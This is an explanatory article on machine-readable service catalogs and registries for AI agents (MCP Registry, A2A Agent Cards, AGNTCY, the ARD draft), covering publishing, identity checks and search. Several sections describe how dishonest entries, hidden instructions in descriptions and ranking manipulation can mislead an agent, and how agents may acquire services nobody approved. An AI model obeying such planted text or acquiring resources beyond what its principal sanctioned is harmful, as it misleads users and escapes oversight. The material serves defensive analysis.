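# Machine-readable service catalogs for AI agents

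## What a service catalog for agents is

A machine-readable service catalog is a list, written for software, of resources that a program can use: tools, datasets, cloud services, paid programming interfaces (APIs), goods for sale and other programs. Each entry describes one resource and how to reach it. Companies now build these catalogs for AI agents, which can search the list, choose a resource and connect to it or pay for it, in some setups without a person choosing the supplier. A registry is a service that collects entries and answers queries about them, although some products sold as registries are plain catalogs. Two practical questions are whether these catalogs let an agent acquire things that nobody planned for it to have, and how easily a dishonest entry can mislead it.

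### Agents, tools and protocols

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The program consults the model to plan, acts on outside tools and services, observes the results and starts again, according to *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that five authors from Ericsson submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The survey treats discovery, which means finding something the agent did not have in advance, as another action in the loop. When the agent's tools are not enough for the task, it queries a catalog and adds what it finds to its working set. The agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that pays.

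A language model produces text, so it acts through tool calls. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its inputs, and the program runs the tool and returns the result. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* puts the number of available tools in the hundreds of thousands. That many descriptions won't fit in a context window, which is why there is interest in having agents search for tools only when a task calls for them.

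The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project defines MCP as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that it was created because every new data source had needed its own custom connection. A program that offers tools through the protocol is an MCP server. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent can't see the other's tools, memory or model. It receives an Agent Card, a JSON file in which the other agent describes itself, and then progress reports on the task. A skill is simpler than either protocol. It is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing one kind of task. Under the Agent Skills format, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill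 when it starts, and reads the full instructions if a task matches.

### One task, from description to invocation

Suppose a concert organiser asks her agent whether to move next weekend's outdoor show in Seattle indoors. The agent can read her calendar and send email, but it has no source of weather forecasts. To get a forecast, it relies on eight stages: describe, publish, index, search, select, authorise, pay and invoke. Some of these took place before she asked.

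A provider first describes its service in a catalog entry. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project that builds directories for agents, gives a sample entry for a weather service from an invented company, Acme. The entry contains an identifier, a display name, a type (MCP server), a web address, two capabilities and some sample queries, such as one for a five-day forecast for Seattle. The provider writes the whole entry, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that this is a weakness in an open network, because a malicious provider can claim capabilities it lacks or pose as a reputable service.

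Acme then publishes the entry, on its own website or by submitting it to a registry, and the registry adds it to an index. Microsoft compares this to a search engine crawling web pages, and notes that whoever runs the discovery service controls the set of answers. The operator of the index has therefore already decided which suppliers the organiser's agent can find when it asks for a forecast.

The agent describes what it needs in ordinary language, and the registry returns matching entries. MCP itself does not provide this search. Jimenez and colleagues note that an MCP application learns about servers from outside the protocol, through its configuration or a separate registry. They also classify discovery by who controls the set of things an agent can find: the maker of the application, a local administrator, a partner whose domain name the agent already knows, or a consortium of organisations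 that trust one another. In the most open case, nobody controls the set. The agent searches the whole Internet, and a resource it finds may refer it to others, so the set grows during the task.

The next step is selection, in which the model reads the returned descriptions and picks one. An Agent Card contains example requests, and Ghumare advises developers that these are closer to product copy than to documentation, because another agent reads them when deciding where to send work.

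An agent that has found a service may still be unable to use it. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compared five registry designs in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* and observed that an Agent Card lists the forms of authentication a service accepts, but the client has to obtain the credentials separately. If Acme requires an access key, the organiser's agent can continue only if she has given it a key or permission to open an account. If Acme charges, the agent also needs a way to pay.

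Invocation is the tool call. The application requests the MCP server's list of tools, the model selects one, such as get_weather, and the application sends the call with "Seattle" as the location. The server returns a few lines of text, and the agent can then advise the organiser or look for a hall.

Real systems merge or drop stages. For example, an agent goes straight to the call if its owner has typed the server's address into a settings file. The useful distinction is between discovery and acquisition, which means gaining use of a resource by connecting, installing, opening an account or paying. A catalog expands the range of resources an agent can find, but the agent may still need credentials or money to use them. If a resource is free and requires no credentials, then for practical purposes any agent that finds it can use it.

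### Who makes the choice

A person can make more or less of the decision, even when the stages are the same. In the most familiar arrangement, which Microsoft describes as ordinary practice, a developer or administrator finds a tool, judges whether it is useful and trustworthy, and connects it. The agent may then call the tool repeatedly, but a person chose the supplier. In a second arrangement, the agent searches and selects, and a person approves the choice before anything happens. In a third, the agent searches, selects, connects and, if necessary, pays without anyone reviewing the choice beforehand.

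Only an agent that acts alone in this way acquires resources "without human selection". The word "autonomous" does not reliably identify such agents, because many products described that way stop and ask a person to confirm. This confirmation is a real but weak check, since the person usually sees only the supplier that the agent proposes, not those it passed over. An agent that acts alone may still work within limits that people set earlier, such as a spending cap or a private registry of vetted suppliers.

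The protocols leave open whether a person must approve an agent's tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that governs tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools. An application can therefore conform whether it asks before every call or never asks.

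Approval can also become outdated, because an MCP server's list of tools may change. The specification lets the server notify the application of a change, but the application's maker decides whether it then asks the person again. Someone who approved a server with three tools may later have an agent using a fourth.

### The precedent of UDDI

People have wanted software to find its own business partners since at least 2000. In September of that year, a group of technology companies announced Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a system of public registries for web services, which one program calls on another over the Internet. The *UDDI Version 2.04 API Specification* (2002), published by OASIS, the standards consortium that took over the project, organises an entry around the questions "who, what, where and how". "Who" meant the name, identifiers and contact details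 of a business. "What" meant industry and product codes with a description of the services, and "where" meant a web or email address. "How" was a pointer to a record of the technical interface, called a tModel. The basic services were free, and anyone could search without an account, though publishers had to sign up first.

In one example from the specification, a company installs software that accepts electronic orders. The software looks up each business that the company has named and checks whether that business advertises a service with the same tModel key as its own. If the keys match, programmers wrote both systems to the same interface. The software can use only interfaces that its programmers prepared for, and a person must supply the list of businesses to check.

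IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the main public UDDI registry on 12 January 2006. Their joint statement, OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, describes the closure as the end of a successful five-year demonstration that held over 50,000 entries. A Microsoft employee was more candid in a blog post, Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), writing that anyone could publish, nobody checked quality or removed old entries, and there was no direct funding for either task. Tonkin (2005), in *UDDI and IESR*, blamed the standard's complexity for its low uptake outside the large vendors. The software architect Stefan Tilkov (2010), in *UDDI R.I.P*, called the official account spin and wrote that the registry had only ever contained test entries and leftovers. He gave no count and was an open critic of the whole family of standards that included UDDI.

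In October 2007, Al-Masri and Mahmoud crawled the public UDDI registries that were still reachable and collected 1,405 references to services. *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* reports that 744 of these (53%) led to dead addresses and only 242 (17%) led to a valid description of a service interface. Of the 3,672 references that the same crawler gathered through web search engines, 80% were valid. Al-Masri and Mahmoud explain that search engines revisit pages and drop dead links, whereas UDDI registries did not check addresses at registration or later. The crawl came too late to measure the main registry in its working life, but it found the same faults that the Microsoft employee had described.

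People also did most of the reading. Vossen, Letz and Hagemann evaluated the public web-service directories and concluded that they best served developers surveying the available services before starting to program. Agents built on language models change this. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), earlier projects encoded meaning in the data, using formal vocabularies that simple programs could process, whereas current agents leave interpretation to the model. A model can read an unfamiliar tool's description, work out from the schema what inputs the tool needs, and call it. No programmer has to prepare for that tool, so an agent can use an entry as soon as it appears.

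The drawback is that the wording of an entry can now influence the program that reads it. A false UDDI entry could send a program to a dead or fraudulent address, but the program ignored the prose. A language model reads the prose, so flattering claims may sway its choice, or it may follow an instruction hidden there. MCP's designers rely on descriptions to influence the model. For example, they advise the maker of a shopping server to state in a tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can consider this when deciding whether to create one. They also require applications to distrust the optional notes on a tool's behaviour unless the notes come from a trusted server. UDDI's other problems remain, because a language model cannot fix a dead address and somebody still has to pay for checking the entries.

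### What the evidence can show

Knowledge about today's catalogs comes from specifications, experiments, measurements of live systems and incident reports. Specifications define what a conforming system must do and may do. They can show that a design permits an agent to connect or pay with nobody watching, but not that any agent does so or that developers follow the recommendations. For example, the MCP text on human approval is evidence that its writers wanted applications to ask for approval, but it doesn't show how many do.

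In an experiment, researchers build a catalog, plant entries in it and change one thing at a time, so they can tell what caused an agent to choose badly. Because they also decide how many entries are harmful and what the agent may do, an attack's success rate in the experiment is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. Results also become outdated quickly, since a newer model may behave differently on the same test.

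Measurements of live catalogs avoid the artificial setting but mostly capture what is visible from outside. Al-Masri and Mahmoud could count dead links but couldn't tell whether anyone used the 242 services that worked. Payment counts have a similar gap, because a payment record may not show whether a person or an agent chose the seller. Incident reports prove that something happened outside a laboratory, often in useful detail, but they don't show how often such incidents happen, and they depend on somebody noticing. That last limit matters most for unplanned acquisition, because a principal who never learns what an agent signed up for can't report it.

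## Specifications for listing tools and agents

### The official MCP Registry

Acme, the invented weather company, needs somewhere to publish its entry. The official place for MCP servers is the MCP Registry, a public catalog that the MCP project runs. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, its main backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which has its own directory of MCP servers. The launch announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025) presents the registry as a starting point for other registries to copy and describes its information as "self-reported".

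A publisher submits one JSON file, server.json, for each version of a server. Model Context Protocol's *v0* (2025), a reference for the registry's data types, gives most of the fields below and their length limits. The project added the title field later.

| Field | What the publisher enters |
|---|---|
| $schema | The edition of the format that the file follows |
| name | A unique name of up to 200 characters, such as io.github.alice/weather-server |
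| title | A display name, such as "Email Integration" |
| description | Free text of up to 100 characters |
| version | A version string that this server has not used before |
| repository, websiteUrl | Links to the source code and to a website |
| packages | Where to download the server, and how an application communicates with it |
| remotes | The web address of a server that is already running |
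| _meta | Extra data of the publisher's choosing, up to 4 KB |

The registry returns this file along with its own data, which it keeps separate: a status (active, deprecated or deleted), the dates of publication and last update, and a flag marking the latest version. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a mirror of the official rules, explains that the registry preserves only the part of _meta reserved for publishers and silently drops the rest. Publishers can't change a version after publishing it, so they have to submit a new one even to correct a typo in the description.

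The record has no field for the server's individual tools, so an application has to request them from the server. The registry therefore never receives the tool descriptions that a model reads when deciding what to call, and the operator of a remote server can rewrite them without changing the registry entry.

### How a publisher proves its name

The Model Context Protocol registry checks that publishers control the names they publish under. To publish under io.github.alice, someone has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish under com.example, they have to show that they control the domain example.com. They generate a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the private key, and put the public key either in the domain's DNS records, which direct its traffic, or in a file at a fixed address on its website. When they log in, their software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry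 checks the signature against the public key on the domain.

GitHub organisations need a stricter rule because they can have many members. The registry now lets only an organisation's owners use its name, since an ordinary member could otherwise publish servers under it or overwrite existing ones.

A second check links the name to the code. If Acme distributes its server through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, the package must contain the server's registry name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the same name in the readme file of Python and .NET packages and in a label on container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Only someone who can publish the package can add the name, so alice can't list Acme's package as hers.

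This second check has been less complete than the first. For MCPB files, which bundle a server for download from GitHub or GitLab, the registry requires a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, but leaves the application that installs the file to verify the hash. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw, fixed in version 1.7.9, that made the registry skip the label check on a container image whenever its host refused a request because of rate limits.

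For remote servers, the registry checks only that the publisher controls the name, not the server's address. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who has proved control of example.com may enter a web address on any other domain, and several publishers may list the same address. Someone unconnected to Acme could therefore list Acme's real server under their own name, with a different description and connection settings. The documentation says that applications should identify an entry by its name and version, and should not treat a shared address as a sign of endorsement. It also advises publishers to use a domain name that matches the server's address, so that users can see the two belong together. Many honest publishers may not follow this advice, in which case a mismatch is poor evidence of fraud.

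### Why the registry holds no code

An entry in the MCP Registry for a downloadable server records where to find the code, which stays on npm, PyPI (the equivalent for Python) or another public package registry. The project relies on those package registries to scan for malware and known vulnerabilities, and on the marketplaces that copy its entries to add further checks. The Model Context Protocol working group responsible for the MCP Registry has excluded hosting server code, running it and ranking servers on behalf of users from the registry's scope.

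This arrangement spares the project much duplicated work, but it covers remote servers badly. A server that exists only at a web address has no package for a registry to scan, so nobody in the chain examines it unless a marketplace does. Even a careful examination can quickly become outdated, because the operator can replace the program without changing the address.

The registry also excludes private servers, such as those on a company's internal network. An organisation that wants its agents to find internal tools has to run its own registry, which can also limit those agents to approved servers.

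### Sub-registries

The project intends applications to query a sub-registry rather than the official registry. A sub-registry copies the official entries, filters them or adds to them, and serves the result in the same format. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* describes how a sub-registry downloads and stores the full list, a page at a time, then requests only the changed entries, perhaps once an hour. The sub-registry can also add its own data to each entry. The sample entry includes a user rating of 4.5, a download count and the date of a security scan that found no vulnerabilities. An application can switch between sub-registries without new code because they all answer requests in the same way.

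The servers an agent can find depend heavily on which sub-registry its application uses. GitHub runs one, the GitHub MCP Registry, and promotes it with endorsements from suppliers such as Dynatrace, whose monitoring software the registry lists. The software company Stacklok publishes a richer format for its ToolHive product. In the sample file from Stacklok's *Registry JSON schema*, an entry for a vulnerability database names the server's three tools, limits its network access to a single outside address, and identifies the automated process that signed the build. These details could help a cautious administrator much more than a 100-character description.

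Search can be crude. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents a sub-registry that looks for the query inside each server's name, and it advises searching for "weather" rather than "weather forecast server". The concert organiser's agent would have to turn a question about rain in Seattle into a word that appears in the name of Acme's server. An agent could instead download many entries and have its model read the descriptions, but these would take up the limited context that search was meant to save.

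### Moderation and present status

The official registry has a permissive moderation policy. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* lists illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work as grounds for removal. Spam includes entries with descriptions full of marketing copy unrelated to what the server does. The maintainers leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities. They warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because they have few resources for it and largely rely on package registries and sub-registries to moderate.

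They also depend on reports. Someone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that hosts the code and open an issue on the project's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they usually change the entry's status to "deleted", but the registry still returns the entry to anyone who requests it. Each sub-registry must check for the new status and remove its own copy. An agent may therefore still find a server that the official registry marked as deleted for malware if the agent's sub-registry hasn't updated.

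The registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025. On 24 October, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025) announced that version 0.1 of its programming interface was frozen, with no breaking changes for at least a month, so that developers could test it before a general release. That release has not happened, and the working group's charter of April 2026 lists it as an idea with no target date. At the end of November 2026, the documentation still warned that the project might reset the data. The charter lists four active members and a weekly half-hour meeting.

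UDDI's public registry had the same problem. The MCP Registry has better proof of who published an entry, and at least has a policy of removing dead servers. It leaves most of the labour-intensive checking to other organisations, so the quality varies by sub-registry.

### Agent Cards

In A2A, each agent publishes its own record, called an Agent Card. An agent at example.com places its card at example.com/.well-known/agent-card.json, and any other agent that knows the domain can fetch it. This address and the card's current fields are part of version 1.0 of the protocol. Ghumare reports that the protocol's developers froze that version on 12 March 2026. In August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

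The fixed address helps only a client that already knows which domain to try. A2A has no standard registry, so developers have to find or build a catalog of agent cards themselves.

specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists eight required fields. Software can act on four of them with little interpretation:

- supportedInterfaces gives the addresses at which the agent accepts work and the communication method for each. The client takes the first one it can use.
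- capabilities states which optional features of the protocol the agent supports, such as sending results as it produces them.
- defaultInputModes and defaultOutputModes give the kinds of data it accepts and returns, such as plain text.

The version field labels the agent's release. The other three fields, name, description and skills, contain the free text a model uses to judge whether the agent suits a task. A "skill" on an Agent Card is a kind of work the agent offers, not a folder of instructions like those described earlier. Each skill has a name, a description and tags, and may include example requests.

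A client can quickly detect a false claim about capabilities because it gets an error when it tries the feature, but false claims about skills are harder to detect. Ghumare points out that A2A defines no shared meaning for skills, so the client must match them to tasks using a model or rules written by its developer. If a card offers "accurate local forecasts", the client can discover that the forecasts are poor only by delegating work and checking the results. The skill description can also contain hidden instructions to the client's model.

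### What a signature on a card proves

An agent's operator can digitally sign its Agent Card, though the protocol doesn't require it. The operator first puts the card in a standard form, with a fixed field order and uniform spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes with a private key. A client converts the card it receives to the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the card's content has changed since the operator signed it.

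The signature is most useful when a client gets a card from a catalog. A client that fetches a card directly from example.com over a secure connection already has reason to think the site's operator put it there. If the card was copied into someone else's index, the client no longer has that evidence, and an attacker could have replaced the address to which clients send their work.

A valid signature doesn't prove who owns the key. In Ghumare's sample code, the signed header includes a web address from which the client can download the public key. An impostor can write a card in Acme's name, sign it with their own key and supply an address for that key, and the signature will be valid. The client needs independent evidence that the key belongs to Acme, such as finding it on Acme's known domain. The specification therefore has the client decide separately whether to trust the organisation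 behind the key.

Catalogs can weaken the protection further by shortening cards. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines a trimmed version with five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It has no signature field, and a signature over the full card would not match the shortened text. A client that reads the trimmed copy has to fetch the original to verify the card.

### The AGNTCY directory

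The directory from AGNTCY, the open-source project behind the sample weather entry, combines a shared index with storage on many hosts. Singh and colleagues describe its main parts in their comparison of registry designs. The hosts maintain a distributed hash table, a lookup system spread over many machines, so that clients can find which hosts hold a record. Publishers sign their records using Sigstore, an open-source signing system, so a client can detect whether a host has altered one. The directory also classifies agents with a common vocabulary of skills. A client can find an agent by category of work without knowing its name, provided the publisher chose the right category.

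Spreading the records across hosts removes the dependence on one operator, but it makes malicious records harder to remove because copies remain available elsewhere after one host stops serving them.

| | MCP Registry | A2A Agent Card | AGNTCY directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with a publicly available server and a GitHub account or domain | Anyone who can place a file on a domain | Anyone with access to a participating host |
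| How a client checks identity | The registry verifies the account or domain behind the name | The card's domain, plus a signature if there is one | Signature on the record |
| Search by task | Left largely to sub-registries | None in the protocol; needs a separate catalog | By skill category |
| Who removes bad entries | Registry maintainers, then each sub-registry | The domain's owner; catalogs can drop their copies | Each host, for its own copies |

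### Proof of publisher and truth of description

Suppose a dishonest company buys a new domain, passes the MCP Registry's DNS check and lists a remote server described as "Accurate five-day forecasts", but the server returns invented figures. The DNS check has still worked correctly, because the entry does come from the domain's owner. The company could also make the same claim in a signed Agent Card, and the signature would be valid.

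Someone would have to call the weather service repeatedly and compare its forecasts with the actual weather to catch the lie. Neither the MCP Registry nor A2A assigns anyone to do this. The registry's terms forbid entries intended to mislead, including, according to Model Context Protocol, those that falsely suggest affiliation with another company. But this rule is enforced only after someone notices the deception and reports it.

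Verified names stop a stranger from publishing under a company's domain, let an organisation restrict its agents to publishers it trusts, and give investigators an account or domain to pursue after an attack. They are most useful when someone already knows the publisher. But agents often search a catalog because they don't know a supplier, and a verified but unfamiliar name gives them little reason to believe the listing's description.

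## The draft standard for searching across catalogs

Even if Acme has proved its name and listed its weather server in the MCP Registry, an agent that searches another registry may never find it. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a draft standard meant to solve this problem. It defines a file in which a company lists its resources on its own website, and a search request that every participating registry must answer in the same format. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Hugging Face, released it on 17 June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, was also one of them.

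Bu and Krishnan (2026) write in *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* that an agent needs to know where a suitable resource is, which one to use, and whether it is safe to connect to. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) covers only the steps before connection. The agent then uses the resource's own protocol, such as MCP or A2A.

The text has changed quickly. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) set out version 0.5 on 28 May, and later drafts renamed the main file and changed the identifiers. According to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery*, three authors controlled all changes in July, with no foundation or charter behind them. ARD has also existed since 30 October as three Internet-Drafts under the name Agent Resource Discovery, according to the PyPI page for *ard-publish*, an independent tool that helps companies publish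 their catalogs. Internet-Drafts are working documents at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

### The case against hand-wired tools and a single catalog

The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* argues in its introduction that agents can already call tools and that the bottleneck is now finding them. An agent can't use a service it doesn't know about, and its user can't ask for one either. Microsoft gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that comes with a small set of built-in tools. An experienced developer might connect dozens more, but these are still a tiny fraction of what exists. Someone has to maintain each connection and set it up again for every other AI product the company uses.

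Microsoft compares this to the early web, when search engines replaced hand-edited directories that could not keep up with new sites. But it doesn't think ordinary web search is enough for agents. Because a tool can act, unlike a web page, an agent needs to know what inputs it takes, what authority it requires and who operates it. This is a good argument for structured descriptions, but the required part of an ARD entry contains neither inputs nor permissions. An agent has to look for them in the fuller description that the entry points to, which may not include them.

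The designers also reject a single global catalog. They expect many discovery services, some broad, some selective and some devoted to one field or one company. Users need different answers because some tools are internal, some require a subscription, and a company may have approved only a few for sensitive data. Microsoft compares the arrangement to DNS, where a company's server can answer queries for private names itself and pass others on, so employees use one service for both. Web search, by contrast, has no standard way to merge public results with a company's own. Microsoft acknowledges that the comparison is limited because DNS looks up a name, while an ARD registry ranks suggestions. A registry operator therefore has far more discretion than a DNS server operator.

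### The catalog file

A publisher lists its resources in a JSON file at a fixed address on its own domain. Version 0.5 called the file ai-catalog.json, and current drafts call it ard.json. The format grew out of Agent Card's *AI Catalog*, a draft for listing AI resources of any kind, and one file can hold entries for MCP servers, agents, skills, datasets, registries and further catalogs. Version 0.5 gives these main fields for an entry:

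| Field | What the publisher enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| identifier | A permanent name that includes the publisher's domain | Yes |
| displayName | A name for people to read | Yes |
| type | The kind of resource, as a standard format label | Yes |
| url or data | Either the address of the full description or the description itself | Yes, exactly one |
| description, tags, capabilities | Free text, keywords and the names of tools | No |
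| representativeQueries | Two to five sample requests | No |
| trustManifest | Evidence of identity, audits and origin | No |

In the current *ARD Specification*, every entry is also JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links field names to published definitions. An entry typically gives the address of a file such as server.json or an Agent Card, and ARD does not replace those files. A registry can therefore index many kinds of resource without interpreting the inner format of each.

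An identifier looks like urn:air:acme.com:travel:concierge. The prefix marks it as a name for an AI resource, acme.com is the publisher, travel is an optional grouping, and concierge is the resource. Because this is a name, not an address, Acme can move the service to another host without changing the identifier. Domain names are already unique, so no central office has to hand out identifiers. The prefix was originally urn:ai, but the rules for such names require at least three letters after urn:, as *ARD URN Identifier* explains. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a survey with evidence up to 31 July whose author discloses using AI, found two early publishers still using the old prefix. The designers had never tagged a release, so publishers had no version to follow.

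Search relies heavily on the sample queries. A registry can convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and compare these with an agent's request. A request about foreign exchange can then match an entry about international money transfers, even with no words in common. A registry can index descriptions as well, so the ard-publish maker's warning that no search will ever return an entry without sample queries is probably too strong. The tool's page also gives sensible advice on wording, recommending "read this PDF and pull out the invoice total" over "enterprise document intelligence".

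Publishers don't always know what people will ask. Dries Buytaert published a catalog for his blog's search function in under an hour, and *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, his post on dri.es, describes its queries as first guesses. The live catalog of Aptos, a blockchain project, includes the query "generate Move code with the Aptos MCP server", which only someone who already knew about the server would use.

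### Four ways to find a catalog

A registry or agent can learn of a catalog in four ways:

- It requests the file at the fixed address on the publisher's domain.
- It reads an "Agentmap" line in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers.
- It follows a link in the code of one of the site's web pages.
- It looks up special records in the domain's DNS settings.

Current drafts require clients to fetch the file at the fixed address, but the DNS records are optional. In *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, the owner of suganthan.com says he skipped the records because he didn't want to change his DNS settings for a draft standard.

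Several of the names involved have changed since May, as a comparison of Bu and colleagues' text with the ard-publish page shows:

| Detail | Version 0.5 | Current drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog file | /.well-known/ai-catalog.json | /.well-known/ard.json |
| Identifier prefix | urn:ai | urn:air |
| Label of the link in a web page | ai-catalog | ard |
| DNS records | _catalog._agents and _search._agents | _index._agents |
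| Type of an MCP server | application/mcp-server+json | application/mcp-server-card+json |

Mistakes in these details produce no error message. A registry that filters by type looks for an exact match, so an entry with an outdated label can drop out of the results. Zuplo (2026), which sells API management software, told publishers of version 0.91 to label the file itself as ordinary JSON. A client that follows the October drafts may not recognize a file with that label as a catalog.

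Publishing a catalog doesn't put it in anyone's index either. Registries must be able to crawl catalogs, but each chooses which domains to visit. According to PyPI, one public registry crawls a list of 100,000 leading domains and won't discover a smaller site unless the owner submits it. At the end of July, API Evangelist found catalogs on nine of 37,751 reachable domains. Google has since added a test for ARD to version 13.5 of Lighthouse, its tool for checking web pages, according to *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026).

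### The search request

Every ARD registry must offer a search operation that clients call with ordinary web requests. The client sends a description of what it needs and can add filters, for example to get only MCP servers or only entries from a certain publisher. The registry returns up to 100 entries per page, ranked by relevance. Each result in the specification's samples has a score and the address of the registry that supplied it. A registry may also offer a plain list for browsing and a summary that counts matching entries by category.

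ARD defines the search contract but supplies no search service, leaving much of the rest to the operator. AGNTCY presents its own directory as one possible storage layer beneath ARD. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations, built its Discover Tool on ARD. The tool searches thousands of skills, machine-learning applications and MCP servers on the site, as well as other ARD services.

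The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures only how well an entry fits the request. Bu and colleagues forbid client software to interpret it as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. For example, a fraudulent travel agency could write excellent sample queries about flights, and its entry would deserve a high relevance score. The rule only works if the client judges safety in some other way. A program that simply connects to the top result is in effect using relevance to judge safety.

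### Federation

ARD registries can pass searches on to one another, which the designers call federation. The client chooses among three modes:

- With "auto", the default, the registry queries other registries itself and merges their results with its own.
- With "referrals", it returns its own results and a list of other registries, and the client decides which of them to query.
- With "none", it searches only its own index.

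In the specification's example, an employee asks an agent to book a flight to Tokyo and file the travel expense report. The agent's software first searches the company's registry with the mode set to "referrals". The registry returns an internal agent for the expense report and refers the software to registries outside the company.

The software follows a referral to a public registry and searches there for an agent that can book flights. In an example of this step from an early Agent Finder guide, the client searches for "book me a flight to Tokyo", asks for three results, and gets a list that includes a "Travel Concierge" from acme.com. The software now has the details it needs to send the booking to the flight-booking agent over A2A and the expense report to the other service over MCP.

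Bu and colleagues also give a sample response from a company registry to a request for a flight-booking agent. The only result is the corporate expense agent, with a score of 97. The numbers are invented, but software that took the top result would have sent the booking to the expense agent.

The referral matters more than the scores because it can lead to a supplier that the company never reviewed. The company chose to list the expense agent, but nobody there may have heard of the travel agent. The published steps go straight from search to use, without a check of the supplier's identity, human approval or payment. A developer could add all three. Without them, an employee's name and travel dates could go to the unreviewed supplier, even though the search began in the company's own registry.

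The client also chooses the mode, so a company that wants its agents to find only approved services can't rely on every agent to request "none". It has to configure its registry to return no outside entries or referrals, and it has to stop agents from querying other registries directly.

In July, the ARD interface worked, but no search had yet crossed from one company's registry to another's. API Evangelist queried four registries that implemented ARD, and every referral led to a second index run by the same operator. The public registry in the specification's federation examples did not exist at its stated address.

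### The trust manifest

ARD addresses whether a resource is safe mainly through the trust manifest, an optional part of an entry. The manifest gives a cryptographic identity for the resource and can include a signature, a record of the resource's origins, and links to documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which outside auditors assess a company's security controls. The domain in the cryptographic identity must match the domain in the entry's identifier. If a stranger lists a tax agent under google.com, a registry or client can demand proof that google.com issued the agent's credentials and reject the entry without it.

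That protects well-known names if somebody checks. The AI Catalog draft lets publishers omit the trust manifest and lets clients ignore it. In one of ARD's examples, a solo developer called Alice publishes a catalog on a GitHub site without a trust manifest. The catalog lists a weather agent with an identifier under hf.co, Hugging Face's domain. Alice has an account at Hugging Face but doesn't control its domain, so a strict check of the domain would have no evidence to use.

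The audit documents have a similar weakness. A client can ask a registry for entries with a SOC 2 report, and the registry looks for that label in the trust manifest. Version 0.5 doesn't require the registry to open the report, so a match may show only that a company claims to have passed an audit. The AI Catalog draft explains how a client can check the claim by fetching the document, comparing its fingerprint with the one in the manifest, and confirming that the certificate is current.

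specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* identifies a more technical problem. The signature covers the trust manifest but not the rest of the entry. An attacker who gains control of Acme's website can change the address in the weather entry to point to a hostile server, and the signature will still be valid. If Acme keeps its public key on the same website, the attacker can replace the key as well. The site's authors removed the signature from their own catalog for these reasons. They recommend signing only when clients can get the key from somewhere that the same break-in would not reach.

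The two drafts also differ on how an identity should match an entry. ARD version 0.5 requires only the domains to match, whereas the AI Catalog draft requires the identity to match the identifier and requires clients to reject any manifest that fails this test. Software that applied the stricter rule literally would reject the travel agent that Bu and colleagues use as an example of a trustworthy entry.

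### Who writes the entries and who ranks them

Publishers write their own descriptions, tags, capability lists and sample queries, and use that text to compete for a place in the results. Nobody has to show that a service can do what its sample queries describe. Zuplo advises publishers to leave the queries out if they can't provide truthful ones, but a dishonest publisher has little reason to follow that advice. The official conformance tool checks the form and number of the queries but can't check whether they are true.

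Web search engines faced the same problem when authors described their own pages in flattering keywords. Links from other websites helped because they were evidence that the page's author had not written. ARD entries have no direct equivalent. Bu and colleagues expect registries to consider the publisher's identity, compliance records and patterns of use alongside the sample queries. Usage data would be the closest substitute for links, but a new registry has little of it, and the specification does not require registries to collect it.

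Tools for improving a catalog's ranking already exist. One command in ard-publish runs a publisher's sample queries against public registries and shows how high its entry ranks and which entries rank above it. A company can use this to learn why agents overlook it, but a dishonest one can also reword its entry and repeat the test until it ranks first. The experiments on poisoned entries, discussed later, measure how much such wording can influence a model.

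Registries can check some things themselves. If a company submits an MCP server through ard-publish, the registry connects to the server and indexes the tools that the server itself reports. This catches tools that don't exist and dead addresses, which filled the old UDDI registries, but not a working server that returns invented forecasts, because the operator also controls what the server reports.

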